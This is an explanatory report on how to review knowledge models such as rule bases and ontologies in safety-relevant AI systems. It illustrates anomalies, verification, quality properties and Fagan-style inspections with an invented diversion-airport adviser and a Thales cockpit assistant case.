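# Design reviews of knowledge models in safety-relevant AI systems

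## What is a knowledge model, and what is a design review?

A knowledge model is an explicit, inspectable representation of what people know about a field, such as medicine or aviation. An AI system may reason from the model, or the model may limit what the system is allowed to do. A design review is a planned, documented examination in which people with assigned roles compare a design with stated criteria and decide whether to accept, change or reject it. Reviews of knowledge models matter most where a mistake can injure someone, such as in software that advises on drug doses or helps a flight crew choose where to land.

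The best-known systems of this kind are expert systems, programs that represent an expert's knowledge and reasoning. Businesses and public agencies adopted them widely in the 1980s. Recently, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), proposed extending its technical guidance on AI to symbolic AI, the family of methods, including expert systems, that work on explicit knowledge.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish two main kinds of AI system: machine learning systems, which learn from data, and logic- and knowledge-based systems, which draw conclusions from rules, facts and relationships that human experts have encoded. Early medical diagnosis programs, for example, used encoded knowledge to reason from a patient's symptoms. Under the guidelines' definition, a database filter or a spreadsheet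 that only executes fixed instructions is not AI, because it does not infer anything.

### The main forms, and the software that uses them

Knowledge models come in several forms, and real systems often mix them.

- A rule base consists of if-then rules: "if the airport is closed, do not recommend it."
- An ontology is a formal statement of the concepts in a domain, their relations and the axioms they obey: "every runway belongs to exactly one airport."
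- A knowledge graph is a web of individual facts, each of which links two things by a named relation: "Northfield Airport – has runway – 09/27."
- A Bayesian network joins variables by arrows and attaches probabilities to them: "given fog at dawn, the chance of poor visibility at nine is 60%." In a causal network the arrows also stand for causes, so that fog can close an airport but closing the airport cannot bring fog.

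None of these does anything until a reasoner, also called an inference engine, draws conclusions from it. Developers often use a ready-made reasoner and write only the knowledge. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, observed that developers then assume the supplier has already checked the reasoner and concentrate on checking the knowledge. They also observed that suppliers rarely specify what their reasoners do. This omission matters because the same rules can produce different advice under different reasoners.

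### An adviser on diversion airports

When a flight cannot reach its destination, the crew diverts to another airport. In an invented example, a program with four rules advises the crew on which airports to consider.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the runway is at least 1,800 m long and the weather is above minima | the airport is suitable |
| R2 | the airport is suitable and fuel is at or above reserve | recommend it |
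| R3 | the airport is closed | do not recommend it |
| R4 | the airport is suitable, fuel is at or above reserve and a hospital is nearby | recommend it |

"Minima" are the worst cloud and visibility in which the crew may land, and "reserve" is the fuel that must remain on arrival. If an airport is open and has a 2,400 m runway, the weather is clear and the aircraft has plenty of fuel, the airport is suitable under R1. R2 combines that conclusion with the fuel condition, and the program recommends the airport. The adviser works in this case, but it has four planted problems.

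R1 wrongly sets the minimum runway length at 1,800 m. The source manual requires 2,100 m, so the adviser accepts a 1,950 m runway that the manual rules out.

R2 and R3 conflict when a closed airport has a long runway and good weather and the aircraft has enough fuel. R2 recommends the airport, and R3 forbids it. The reasoner determines what the crew sees. One reasoner follows the last rule, another gives priority to prohibitions, and a third displays both answers.

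Whenever R4 applies, R2 already makes the same recommendation, since R2 does not require a hospital. Deleting R4 would therefore change no advice, but keeping it could cause an error later. If a maintainer repairs the conflict by adding "and the airport is open" to R2 but forgets R4, R4 will still recommend closed airports that have a hospital nearby.

No rule covers a missing weather report. A reasoner that treats unknown conditions as false will leave the airport off its list without warning, while one that treats them as unknown may stop and request input. If the surrounding software substitutes yesterday's report, R1 will use outdated weather data.

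The computer scientist Alun Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, lists standard names for three of these problems. The useless R4 is a redundancy, the clash over closed airports is a conflict, and the uncovered input is a deficiency. All three are anomalies, meaning suspicious logical patterns that may or may not be symptoms of a fault. A fault is something actually wrong in the knowledge model, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that a developer may have intended an anomaly, since some expert-system tools permit conflicting rules so that a program can offer several conclusions. But Preece says redundancy typically indicates that something is missing, and R4 seems to fit this pattern. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted hospitals to count for something, perhaps when a passenger is ill, but no one added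 the rule that would have made them count.

The rules would be equally free of anomalies with a runway length of 1,800 m, 2,100 m or 18 m. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter in a handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, separates logical from semantic validation to deal with such cases. Logical validation checks whether the conclusions can all be true together and whether every input leads to one. Semantic validation checks whether the knowledge is true and sufficient for the intended use. A knowledge model can therefore pass every logical check and still be wrong. The chapter illustrates the distinction with Euclidean and spherical geometry, which are both free of contradiction, although Euclidean geometry fits everyday life and spherical geometry fits long-distance navigation.

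### Three levels at which to review the same knowledge

The rules in the table are only one description of the adviser's knowledge. Preece distinguishes descriptions at three levels, which developers produce roughly in order, and matches different checks to each level.

| Level | What it contains | In the airport adviser | Checks that apply, after Preece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model | Real-world things and their relations, with no computing choices | "A suitable airport has a long enough runway and weather fit for landing" | Inspection; static verification if the model is formal; comparison with the design model |
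| Design model | Data structures and processes | Runway length is a number in metres; the search works backwards from "recommend" | Inspection; static verification; formal proof; comparison with the levels above and below |
| Implemented system | The running program | R1 to R4 in a rule language, with a reasoner | Inspection; static verification; testing; comparison with the design model |

In static verification, software searches the model for anomalies without running it. A formal proof shows mathematically that the model meets a formally stated requirement.

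Who can usefully take part in a review depends on the level being reviewed. A domain expert, such as a pilot or a pharmacist, will usually find a rule language unfamiliar, so Preece recommends showing experts the conceptual model, often as a diagram. The knowledge engineer, who turns domain knowledge into a formal model, can work at all three levels. Comparing levels is also useful because knowledge gets lost between them. For example, the pilots may have agreed that an airport with no weather report is unsuitable, and the conceptual model may record this correctly, but the programmer who wrote R1 left it out. Someone who reads only the conceptual model will rightly approve it and miss the omission in R1.

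Research has covered the levels very unevenly. Preece examined five studies of how well checking methods work on knowledge-based systems. All five applied the methods directly only to implemented systems, almost all of which were rule bases. The studies therefore did not test the advice to review the conceptual model early, though that advice may well be sound.

### Verification and validation

The literature on checking consistently distinguishes verification, which establishes whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it meets the real needs of its users. Preece quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system".

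Verification will expose the runway fault if the specification has 2,100 m and R1 has 1,800 m. But if someone copied 1,800 m into the specification too, R1 satisfies it, and only a reviewer who goes back to the manual, or asks a pilot who knows it, can find the fault. Preece regards verification as essentially objective and validation as partly subjective, because validation compares formal statements with informal ones, including those in an expert's head.

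The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995), a draft that the agency circulated for comment, adds evaluation, which covers whether users accept the system and whether it helps them in the field. A correct program can fail evaluation because it is cumbersome or needs data that users don't have available. For example, an advisory system might fail if it required a flight crew to type in runway lengths during an emergency.

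### Reviews, inspections, walk-throughs, audits and tests

Reviews go by many names, but in all of them, according to Process Impact, "someone other than the creator" of a product examines it to find errors. The engineering association IEEE (2008) defined five types in its standard for software reviews and audits: management reviews, technical reviews, inspections, walk-throughs and audits. IEEE made that standard inactive in November 2019, but its vocabulary is still the usual starting point.

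In this report, a design review is closest to a technical review, in which qualified people judge whether a piece of work is fit for its purpose. It differs from a management review, which covers progress, money and staff.

Inspection is the most formal kind of review. Trained reviewers read the work itself, in this case rule by rule, and log each fault. Inspection also has exit criteria. IEEE's *Software reviews* explains that the work cannot move forward until it meets a defined threshold. Preece uses "inspection" more loosely, to mean little more than an expert proofreading the text, so a reader comparing studies needs to know which kind of inspection the reviewers did.

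In a walk-through, the author leads the review. The knowledge engineer might take three pilots through R1 to R4 and explain each rule, partly to teach them how the adviser works. The pilots may well spot the closed-airport conflict, but they are hearing the author's account of the rules, and an author who believes 1,800 m is correct will present it with confidence.

An audit is an independent check on whether a product or process complies with a standard, contract or procedure. An auditor may ask for a signed record that somebody compared R1 with the manual, but does not need to open the manual.

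Testing differs from all of these because it runs the system. A tester enters an airport, reads the advice and compares it with the right answer. This requires an executable program and an independent source for the right answer. If the expert who supplied the 1,800 m figure also supplies the expected results, a test with a 1,950 m runway will pass even if that figure is wrong.

O'Reilly's *Participate in Reviews*, a textbook section, lists inspections, walk-throughs, audits and peer reviews as different in principle but often done in much the same way, so the heading on a review record is weak evidence of what the reviewers did. The general standards also allow reviews of more than program code. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2017) provides a framework for reviewing any work product at any phase of its life, including an ontology or a rule base, although it is not specific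 to either.

### When a system is safety-relevant

A system is safety-relevant when its wrong, late or missing output can contribute to physical harm. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) set a more exact test in a regulation amending the EU's AI Act. They define a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This definition covers the diversion adviser but not a program that ranks airports by the comfort of their lounges, although most of the legal requirements for the adviser would come from aviation law.

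The Federal Highway Administration warns that an expert system has no common sense, so a fault in its knowledge can produce advice that an expert would find ridiculous but a user with little expertise may not recognise as wrong. NASA recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software components related to safety or mission success.

Some rules in a safety-relevant system deserve more attention than others. Preece separates minimum requirements, which often state what a system must never do, from desired requirements, which concern the quality of its answers. "Never recommend a closed airport" is a minimum requirement, and "list the most convenient airport first" is a desired one. *Validating Underlying Knowledge* recommends extending the hazard analysis (the study of how a system could cause harm) into the knowledge model to identify the assumptions that safety depends on. The runway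 figure in R1 is one such assumption.

### Why explicit knowledge needs its own kind of review

Ordinary code review is not enough for a rule base, even though a rule base is a kind of program. O'Keefe and O'Leary explain that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, so the software can be free of bugs while the model is mistaken. Unlike a compiler, which must follow a published language standard, a model is never perfect. It is good enough only for some uses; for example, 1,800 m might be exactly right for a lighter aircraft. Reviewers therefore need to know the intended use and to include somebody who knows the subject. The order of the rules on the page also misleads reviewers. Most ordinary code shows the sequence of instructions, but the effect of R3 depends on R2 and on a reasoner that is not in the rules.

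In a trained neural network, by contrast, the knowledge lies in a large number of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for the minimum runway length. Reviewers have to examine the training data and the network's behaviour instead. The AI Act reflects this difference. Its data-quality requirements for high-risk systems cover training, validation and testing data if developers train the system on data, but only testing data if they don't. The content of a rule base is therefore left to other checks. Review is the obvious choice, because a reviewer can compare the 1,800 in R1 with the relevant page of the manual.

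This advantage shrinks as the model grows. The Federal Highway Administration cautions that people struggle to understand knowledge bases with hundreds of rules and dozens of variables. Even so, its staff worked through a 327-rule system for road maintenance with pen and paper, using a computer for the heavier mathematics, and found programming errors that neither the developers nor the users had known about.

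## Which properties should a review check?

"Trustworthy" is too vague a criterion for reviewers to apply directly to a rule such as R1. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023) quotes a draft international standard that defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". To verify that a knowledge model meets those expectations, reviewers first have to break them down into properties that the model either has or lacks. The table defines eight such properties and gives an example of how the diversion-airport adviser could violate each one.

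| Property | Definition | A violation in the adviser | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No permitted input leads to conclusions that cannot all be true | R2 recommends a closed airport and R3 forbids it | Logic, after experts declare which statements exclude each other |
| Completeness | Every permitted input leads to a conclusion, and the model uses everything that experts consider relevant | No rule covers a missing weather report | Logic for the first half, a domain expert for the second |
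| Correctness | The content is true of the domain, for the intended use | R1 accepts 1,800 m where the manual requires 2,100 m | An authoritative source or a domain expert |
| Task fit | The model contains what the intended function needs and nothing more | R4 mentions hospitals, but no advice depends on them | A domain expert and a knowledge engineer together; software can list unused items |
| Traceability | Every rule or axiom names the source that justifies it | R1 cites no page of the manual | Software for absent references; a reader for whether the source supports the rule |
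| Intelligibility | The people who review, use and maintain the model can understand it | A pilot cannot tell what happens when R2 and R3 both apply | Those people, by trying |
| Bounded reasoning time | The reasoner always finishes within a stated time on the intended hardware | Advice arrives after the crew has had to choose | Measurement can reveal an overrun; only a proof or a worst-case analysis can exclude one |
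| Maintainability | Someone can change one part without unnoticed effects elsewhere | Repairing R2 but not R4 leaves some closed airports recommended | Engineers' judgement, helped by software that finds duplicated knowledge |

Software can help check most of these properties. Only consistency is close to a purely logical matter, and even there someone has to specify which statements cannot be true together.

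### Four logical anomalies in a rule base

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorts the logical problems of rule bases into four types: redundancy, ambivalence (meaning conflict), circularity and deficiency. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (Preece and Shinghal, 1994) defines them in first-order logic.

In this framework a rule has the form L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₘ → M, meaning that the reasoner concludes M if all the conditions L hold. Besides the rules, the developers declare the possible inputs, the outputs the system may report, and the semantic constraints. A semantic constraint is a set of statements that cannot all be true, such as {male(x), pregnant(x)}. Constraints are domain knowledge too and can be wrong, as this one is for some transgender men.

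An environment E is any set of inputs that breaks no constraint. R is the rule base, and r is one rule in it. R ∪ E ⊢ H means that H follows from the rules and inputs together.

| Anomaly | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | For every E, R ∪ E and (R − {r}) ∪ E yield the same outputs | Deleting rule r never changes what the system reports |
| Ambivalence | For some E and some constraint C, R ∪ E ⊢ L for every L in C | Some legitimate input leads to conclusions that exclude each other |
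| Circularity | For some E, r concludes H and can fire from E ∪ {H} but not from E | The rule needs its own conclusion as an input |
| Deficiency | For some E, there is no output G such that R ∪ E ⊢ G | Some legitimate input produces no answer |

Each type has simpler special cases. A rule is redundant if it can never fire, for instance because it applies only to people who are both undergraduates and graduate students. It is also redundant if nothing uses its conclusion, and Preece and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that concludes "PROFESOR", a misspelling that no other rule contains. A typical deficiency is a missing value, as when there are rules for small and large sizes but none for medium.

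In the airport adviser, R4 is redundant because R2 subsumes it, reaching the same conclusion from fewer conditions. R2 and R3 are ambivalent, but whether software can detect this depends on how the programmer wrote their conclusions. If "do not recommend" is the logical negation of "recommend", software can detect the contradiction automatically. If it is a separate label, such as "reject", someone must first declare that "recommend" and "reject" exclude each other.

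The missing weather report is a deficiency, because no rule fires without it. The same definition also makes an open airport with a 1,500 m runway a deficiency, because the adviser gives no output there, although its designers probably intended that. The adviser has no circularity, but it would if a new rule made suitability depend on a recommendation and there were no other way to establish either.

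The wrong runway length fits none of the four definitions. R1 can fire and R2 uses its conclusion, so R1 is not redundant. No declared constraint excludes a suitable airport with a 1,950 m runway, so R1 causes no ambivalence. R1 does not need its own conclusion, so it is not circular. The wrong figure causes slightly less deficiency than the right one, because with 2,100 m in R1 the adviser would give no answer for runways between the two lengths. Software could report this fault if someone declared that no suitable airport has a runway shorter than 2,100 m, but anyone who knew that could have corrected R1 instead.

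### Why an anomaly is only a symptom

Preece and Shinghal ran their checking program on five completed systems and investigated the causes of the anomalies it reported. Only some of the anomalies they give as examples were faults.

In a NASA demonstration system for diagnosing equipment faults, one rule required a control mode to be off and a gyro to be on. This combination was impossible, so the rule could never fire or report the failure it was meant to catch. The anomaly was redundancy, and the fault that caused it was a single wrong word, "off" instead of "on" for the control mode.

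In a British system for planning patients' care, a rule about lucid patients was redundant because two newer rules together had the same effect. The developers had introduced the idea of an "irrelevant assessment" but had not updated the rest of the rule base to match. Deleting the redundant rule would have removed a sign that the update was unfinished.

A telephone fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada had two rules for overlapping patterns of warning lamps. One listed four lamps and the other listed three of the same four, so the longer rule was formally redundant. The system still gave the right advice, because the reasoner tried rules in the order they appeared and the developers had put the longer one first. The checking program also reported a missing rule for the case where the user had replaced a fuse that had not blown. This was not a fault, because the system asked about replacing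 a fuse only after the user had reported a blown one.

Preece and Shinghal found that three kinds of anomaly were the least likely to be faults: overlapping rules that the reasoner puts in the right order, loops that the designers intended, and gaps where the right response is to do nothing. A reviewer should still record them. In the Bell Canada system, part of the knowledge was in the order of the rules, not in their text. A maintainer who sorted the rules alphabetically, or moved them to another reasoner, could have changed the advice without editing any rule. The developers could have repaired this by adding the condition "and the fourth lamp is off" to the shorter rule, but they left the rules alone because the change would have made them more complex.

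Maintainability can also conflict with speed. Preece and colleagues describe redundant rules that developers add as shortcuts, so that the reasoner reaches a common conclusion in one step instead of three. Such a rule may be worth keeping, but anyone who changes the original three steps has to remember the shortcut.

### Correctness and traceability

A reviewer cannot use logic to settle whether 1,800 m is right. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, the highway handbook's chapter, recommends instead asking at least four experts whether each important assumption is true or false. The assumptions are mixed with other statements so that "true" and "false" are about equally likely to be right and the experts cannot guess which answer the developers want. Four experts answering at random would all choose "true" only one time in 16, so the chapter treats unanimous agreement among four as reasonable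 support.

Experts must also mark a statement false if it is only sometimes true, which guards against rules whose conditions are too broad. A pilot would mark R2 false, because a suitable airport that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach is no use if it is closed.

The coin-toss calculation rules out guesswork but not a shared mistake. For example, four pilots who all flew the same lighter aircraft might agree on 1,800 m. Experts also have to say what is missing, because agreement about the existing rules would not reveal an omission. The handbook gives the example of a small rule-based investment adviser that has no logical errors but uses only a client's appetite for risk and discretionary income, ignoring debt and age.

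Traceability makes many of these votes unnecessary. If R1 cites a page of the aircraft manual, one reviewer can open the manual and settle the matter. The reviewer still has to read both texts, because a rule can differ from its source even when the two appear side by side.

A published example comes from *Hybrid MKNF for Aeronautics Applications* (Nair Sheela, De Grancey and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research prototype that reads the official notices telling pilots about runway closures and similar changes. According to the paper, each notice must include a start time and an end time, and the system should exclude a notice if either is missing. But the printed rule excludes a notice only if the start time *and* the end time are missing, so a notice with no end time would get through. The rule is an illustration in a research paper, not flight software, and replacing it with two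 separate rules would fix the problem. A logical check would accept either "and" or "or", but someone who compares the rule with the sentence it implements can see the mismatch.

### Ontologies and missing information

A review of an ontology should also check for unsatisfiable concepts, which cannot have members without a contradiction. Suppose an ontology declares that no runway is both open and closed, and an engineer then defines "emergency-only runway" as a kind of both open runway and closed runway. Nothing can belong to the new concept. A reasoner can detect this, and it is almost certainly a fault, since nobody would deliberately define a kind of runway that cannot exist. A domain expert still has to decide which statement is wrong, and it may be the one that says a runway cannot be both open and closed.

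The ontology as a whole remains consistent until someone records an actual emergency-only runway. It then contains a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Reviewers therefore need to know how the reasoner handles contradictory facts, which can easily come from outside, for example when two agencies disagree about a runway. The reasoner that Nair Sheela and colleagues tested separates contradictory answers from consistent ones and can continue working with the rest.

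Ontologies usually follow the open-world assumption, under which anything not stated is unknown rather than false. Rule languages often follow the closed-world assumption, under which anything not known to be true counts as false. The difference can easily mislead a reviewer. For example, one axiom in the aeronautics prototype classes an airport as closed if all its runways are closed. If the ontology lists two runways at an airport and both are closed, a person would conclude that the airport is closed. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner cannot conclude this unless the engineer states that the airport has only two runways, because there might be a third, unlisted runway.

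The closed-world assumption has the opposite danger, because it treats anything not known to be true as false. The prototype treats a runway as open unless it has a record of a closure. Nair Sheela and colleagues accept this default for closures but require explicit confirmation that a runway is clear of obstacles, because the absence of an obstacle report does not show that it is clear. No logical check could show that the two cases need different treatment, so for every "not" in a rule, a reviewer has to ask a domain expert whether missing information is good enough evidence.

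### Competency questions

A competency question is a question the knowledge model must be able to answer. Developers write these questions at the start as requirements and later use them as tests. Silva Pinto (2023), for instance, designed competency-based questions for a prototype that explains anomalies in aircraft electronics, such as a tampered electronic flight bag that displays the wrong speed.

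Suitable questions for the airport adviser would include:

- Which airports have a runway long enough for this aircraft?
- Which airports have no current weather report?
- For which airports does a nearby hospital change the recommendation?

The adviser has a length for each runway, so it will answer the first question, but its answer will include the 1,950 m runway, and only someone with the manual will see that this is wrong. It cannot answer the second question because the rules cannot express that a report is missing. The answer to the third is "none", which should lead a reviewer to ask why R4 mentions hospitals.

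Competency questions also give reviewers a practical test of task fit. Something is missing from the model if it can't answer one of the questions, and a concept that no question uses may be surplus. The test covers only the questions on the list, so if nobody thinks to ask about closed airports, the conflict between R2 and R3 will stay hidden.

### The Thales cockpit assistant

Few developers have published what happened when they tried to meet such properties in a safety-critical product. De-Grancey and Audouy (2023), in *Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an assistant that the French company Thales was developing for aircraft cockpits. It was meant to detect when the destination airport becomes unreachable, explain why to the crew and suggest diversion airports. One part of its ontology contains general knowledge about aviation, and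 another contains the facts of the current flight. An existing reasoner, HermiT, answers queries and checks whether the situation is consistent. If it is not, HermiT explains the error and looks for the root cause.

De-Grancey and Audouy argue that certifying such a system adds a new requirement, task fit, which means that the knowledge base must contain the elements necessary and sufficient for its function in the intended operating conditions, "and no more". They started from a general ontology of European air traffic management and kept only what the assistant needed. This cut the ontology from 1,177 classes to 97 and from 34,576 axioms to 5,989. The class hierarchy went from eight levels to five, and the number of paths through it fell from 2,256 to 127.

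The cuts make the model much easier to inspect, but the 97 remaining classes may not be the right ones. De-Grancey and Audouy report that choosing the relevant concepts took a high level of expertise in knowledge-base design, which made the result hard to assess. They hoped that software measurements could help ordinary software engineers assess it. Depth was useful, since a shallower hierarchy gives simpler explanations. But they found it hard to relate "tangledness", which reflects how often classes have several parents, to design quality. None of these measurements depends on the task, so a model could score well on all of them and still lack a concept the task needs, such as a closed runway.

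De-Grancey and Audouy then tested the whole system as a black box, checking its outputs without examining the reasoning that produced them. They wrote descriptions of flight situations by hand, varied them and planted errors for the assistant to find. The assistant gave the expected output every time, and the same output whenever they repeated a test. They considered this insufficient because hand-written tests cannot cover every situation an aircraft may meet, and they knew of no tool that generates inconsistent situations automatically. For highly critical tasks, they would prefer a formal demonstration.

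Timing was the clearest failure. The specification allowed 1,000 milliseconds for an answer. De-Grancey and Audouy ran each test at least 100 times and found that response times varied widely for every task except simple queries, and that some runs exceeded the limit. The assistant's answers were therefore deterministic, but its response times were not. They called this unacceptable, and noted that reasoners of this type were already known to struggle with more than about 1,000 axioms, while their ontology had nearly 6,000 even after the cuts.

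Later work has explained part of the variation but has not removed the problem. Amari (2024), in *Optimisation of Reasoning over Ontologies on Embedded Hardware for Avionics-Context Semantic-Aware*, ran HermiT 1,000 times on a single ontology of 9,227 axioms. On an ordinary laptop with other programs running, the times varied widely. On a second computer, isolated from such interference, most runs took between 19 and 20 seconds. The reasoner was more predictable in isolation but still far too slow for a one-second limit. A thousand runs cannot prove that the next one will not take longer, and Amari lists a guaranteed worst-case time as an open question. Testing a solution on the real assistant also remained a future goal.

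Nair Sheela and colleagues, who include De Grancey, took a different approach in their prototype for pilots' notices, translating the ontology and rules into a logic program in advance so that the aircraft runs only the translated program. This greatly reduced memory use for most queries, although complex recursive queries still needed substantial computing resources the first time they ran. But reviewers also have to check the translation, because the aircraft no longer runs the ontology that the experts approved. The translation handles negation in a new way. Nair Sheela and colleagues expect it to preserve the meaning of the rules but have left the formal proof to later work.

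### Where published lists of properties disagree

There is no standard list of properties to check in a knowledge model. *A Conceptual Model for Ontology Quality Assessment*, a systematic review by Wilson, Goonetillake and colleagues, found no universally agreed method for specifying or evaluating ontology quality. Published lists differ in scope and in how thoroughly they cover knowledge.

| List | Main headings |
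|---|---|
| Ontology Summit (2013) | Intelligibility, fidelity, craftsmanship, fitness, deployability |
| OQuaRE, an ontology-quality framework | Includes consistency, redundancy, tangledness, cohesion and functional adequacy |
| Autonomous systems (2023) | Functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability, ethics |
| Confiance.ai (2024) | Data, information and knowledge quality; dependability; operability; robustness; explainability; human control |

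The Ontology Summit's list, which guided the Thales team, is the closest to the eight properties above. Neuhaus, Vizedom and colleagues (2013) set it out in *Towards Ontology Evaluation across the Life Cycle*, though the Ontolog Forum, whose community produced the list, describes its results as preliminary. The OQuaRE headings, as they appear in *Supporting the analysis of ontology evolution processes*, focus more on logical structure. The list in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) comes from a literature review and concerns whole systems, so it gives a reviewer of rules very little help.

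Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for critical systems, has published several lists of properties. A one-page poster by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, groups them by engineering discipline. It puts traceability under algorithms, maintainability under software, and "data and knowledge quality", as a single item, under data and knowledge engineering. The six headings in the table come from a review by Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, who warn that even a familiar word such as "accuracy" means different things to a safety engineer and a data engineer. The choice of group can also be arbitrary. Explainability could belong under ethics or under interaction with users, and Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the programme simply chose one.

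They also say that the programme's properties apply to the knowledge in symbolic AI. However, Awadid and colleagues' quality measures are for data. Their score for the correctness of a value is 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance from the true value. For R1, the distance between 1,800 m and 2,100 m is 300, which gives a score of about 0.003. In kilometres, the distance is 0.3 and the score is about 0.77. The score for the same fault therefore depends on the choice of scale, which somebody has to justify. The formula also requires the true value, and a reviewer who knows the true value can see the error without a score.

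Mattioli and colleagues accept that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, because it is not a physical quantity that can be compared with a reference. They propose converting each property to a scale from 0 to 1 and combining the scores, for example with a weighted sum, though they concede that this resembles adding apples and oranges. They also point out that a weighted sum treats the properties as independent, which they often are not. In 2023 they were still working on better ways to combine the scores.

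For a safety review, the bigger problem is that a good overall score can hide a dangerous fault. If the airport adviser scored 1 on seven of the eight properties and 0 on correctness, its unweighted average would be 0.875. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes the same objection to composite scores for generative AI, arguing that strength on one dimension cannot compensate for serious failure on another. The argument also applies well to knowledge models, because fast, consistent and readable rules do not help a crew if they recommend a runway that is too short. Mattioli and colleagues also mention taking the lowest score instead of the average, which would at least reveal the failure. Reviewers can avoid the problem altogether by recording a separate decision, with its evidence, for each property.

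## How is a review run, and who takes part?

Reviewers who have to record a decision on every property need a fixed order of work, or they will spend their time on whichever rule someone objects to first. The usual order comes from Michael Fagan, who developed software inspection at IBM in the 1970s. His *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) divides an inspection into an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) adds a separate planning step before these. The ISO/IEC review standard is similar but makes the overview and the meeting optional. Fagan and NASA were writing about software, so most of the steps need some change for a rule base or an ontology.

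### From entry criteria to exit decision

Entry criteria are the conditions the material must meet before the review starts. Fagan's code inspections, for example, started only once the program compiled cleanly. NASA makes the author responsible for meeting the criteria. For a knowledge model, sensible criteria are that the model loads in the reasoner, a checking program has searched it for anomalies, every rule cites a source, and the reviewers receive those sources with the rules.

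Reviewers also need written requirements, and many projects have had none. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert) reports an early-1990s survey of 70 people, nearly all expert-system developers and most in aerospace. The survey found that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements. Without them, reviewers can still find contradictions, but they cannot verify the rules against a specification.

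The moderator leads the review and plans it by deciding its purpose, the part of the model it covers, the properties to check, the participants and the exit criteria. For a knowledge model, the plan should also fix the edition of each source and the version of the reasoner, since a change in either can change the right answer. Review time is hard to estimate. Fagan's figure for the meeting was about 130 lines an hour for operating-system designs, and IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to work out its own. A rule such as R1 takes seconds to read, but checking it could take an hour if the manual is long. Fagan's limit on meetings probably applies better to knowledge models than his hourly figure does. Teams found fewer errors after two hours, so he advised stopping there and holding at most two sessions a day.

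At the overview, the author explains the background. Reviewers of a knowledge model mainly need to know what the reasoner does when two rules conflict and whether it treats missing information as false or as unknown. The author should not defend individual rules, because that would turn the overview into a walk-through.

Each reviewer then prepares alone. Fagan wanted reviewers to use this time to understand the design, and he expected them to find most errors in the meeting. ISO/IEC instead asks each reviewer to search for problems individually and usually to log them before the meeting. This seems to suit knowledge models better, because comparing a rule with its source is work for one person, and doing it in a meeting would waste the other reviewers' time.

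In Fagan's meeting, a reader, usually the programmer who will implement the design, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. They discuss it only until they agree that it is an error, then move on without looking for a solution. Experts find this rule hard to keep because they work out solutions for a living, but if they redesign R1 for half an hour, they have half an hour less to read R2.

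Each finding in the log has a type (missing, wrong or extra) and a severity (major or minor). One entry in Fagan's sample log, classed as wrong and major, records that a program uses the wrong variable when counting the spaces before a name. ISO/IEC adds a status: rejected, noted without action, or to be addressed. "Noted without action" is useful for knowledge models, where an anomaly may be deliberate. Severity should depend on the harm a fault could cause. For example, the runway fault in R1 is only one wrong number, but it could put an aircraft off the end of a runway.

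The moderator issues a written report within a day, the author makes the repairs, and the moderator confirms that every finding has an answer. If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, Fagan's team inspects all of it again. Below that figure, the moderator decides how much to recheck.

The exit decision depends on criteria that the team set before it knew the findings. Without them, Fagan warned, a checkpoint is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". For a safety-relevant model, the criteria might require that no major finding is open and that each property has a recorded decision with its evidence. Someone outside the meeting also has to be responsible for the result. IEEE (2008) compares a review to a subroutine. The review returns a list of anomalies and actions to the wider project, which has to resolve them.

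### Who takes part

| Role | Work in the review | What this person is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Checks the entry criteria, leads the meeting, follows up the repairs | The group has skipped a rule, or has given way to its most senior member |
| Author | Explains the background, answers questions, makes the repairs | The original purpose of a rule that now looks pointless |
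| Recorder | Writes down each finding with its type, severity and owner | A finding is too vague for anyone to act on |
| Domain expert | Compares the model with practice and with the sources | Knowledge that is false, out of date or absent |
| Knowledge engineer | Reads the formal text and paraphrases it | A rule does something different from what the expert supposes |
| Safety engineer | Traces conclusions to hazards and sets severity | A small fault can lead to serious harm |
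| Independent reviewer | Examines the model with no stake in its acceptance | An assumption that the whole project shares |

The author of a knowledge model is normally a knowledge engineer, so the review needs a second knowledge engineer who did not write the rules. Seven people are a lot for one meeting. Fagan thought four was a good size, and in his process the moderator also kept the log. He preferred a moderator from an unrelated project. The moderator had to be a competent programmer but did not need to be an expert on the program under inspection.

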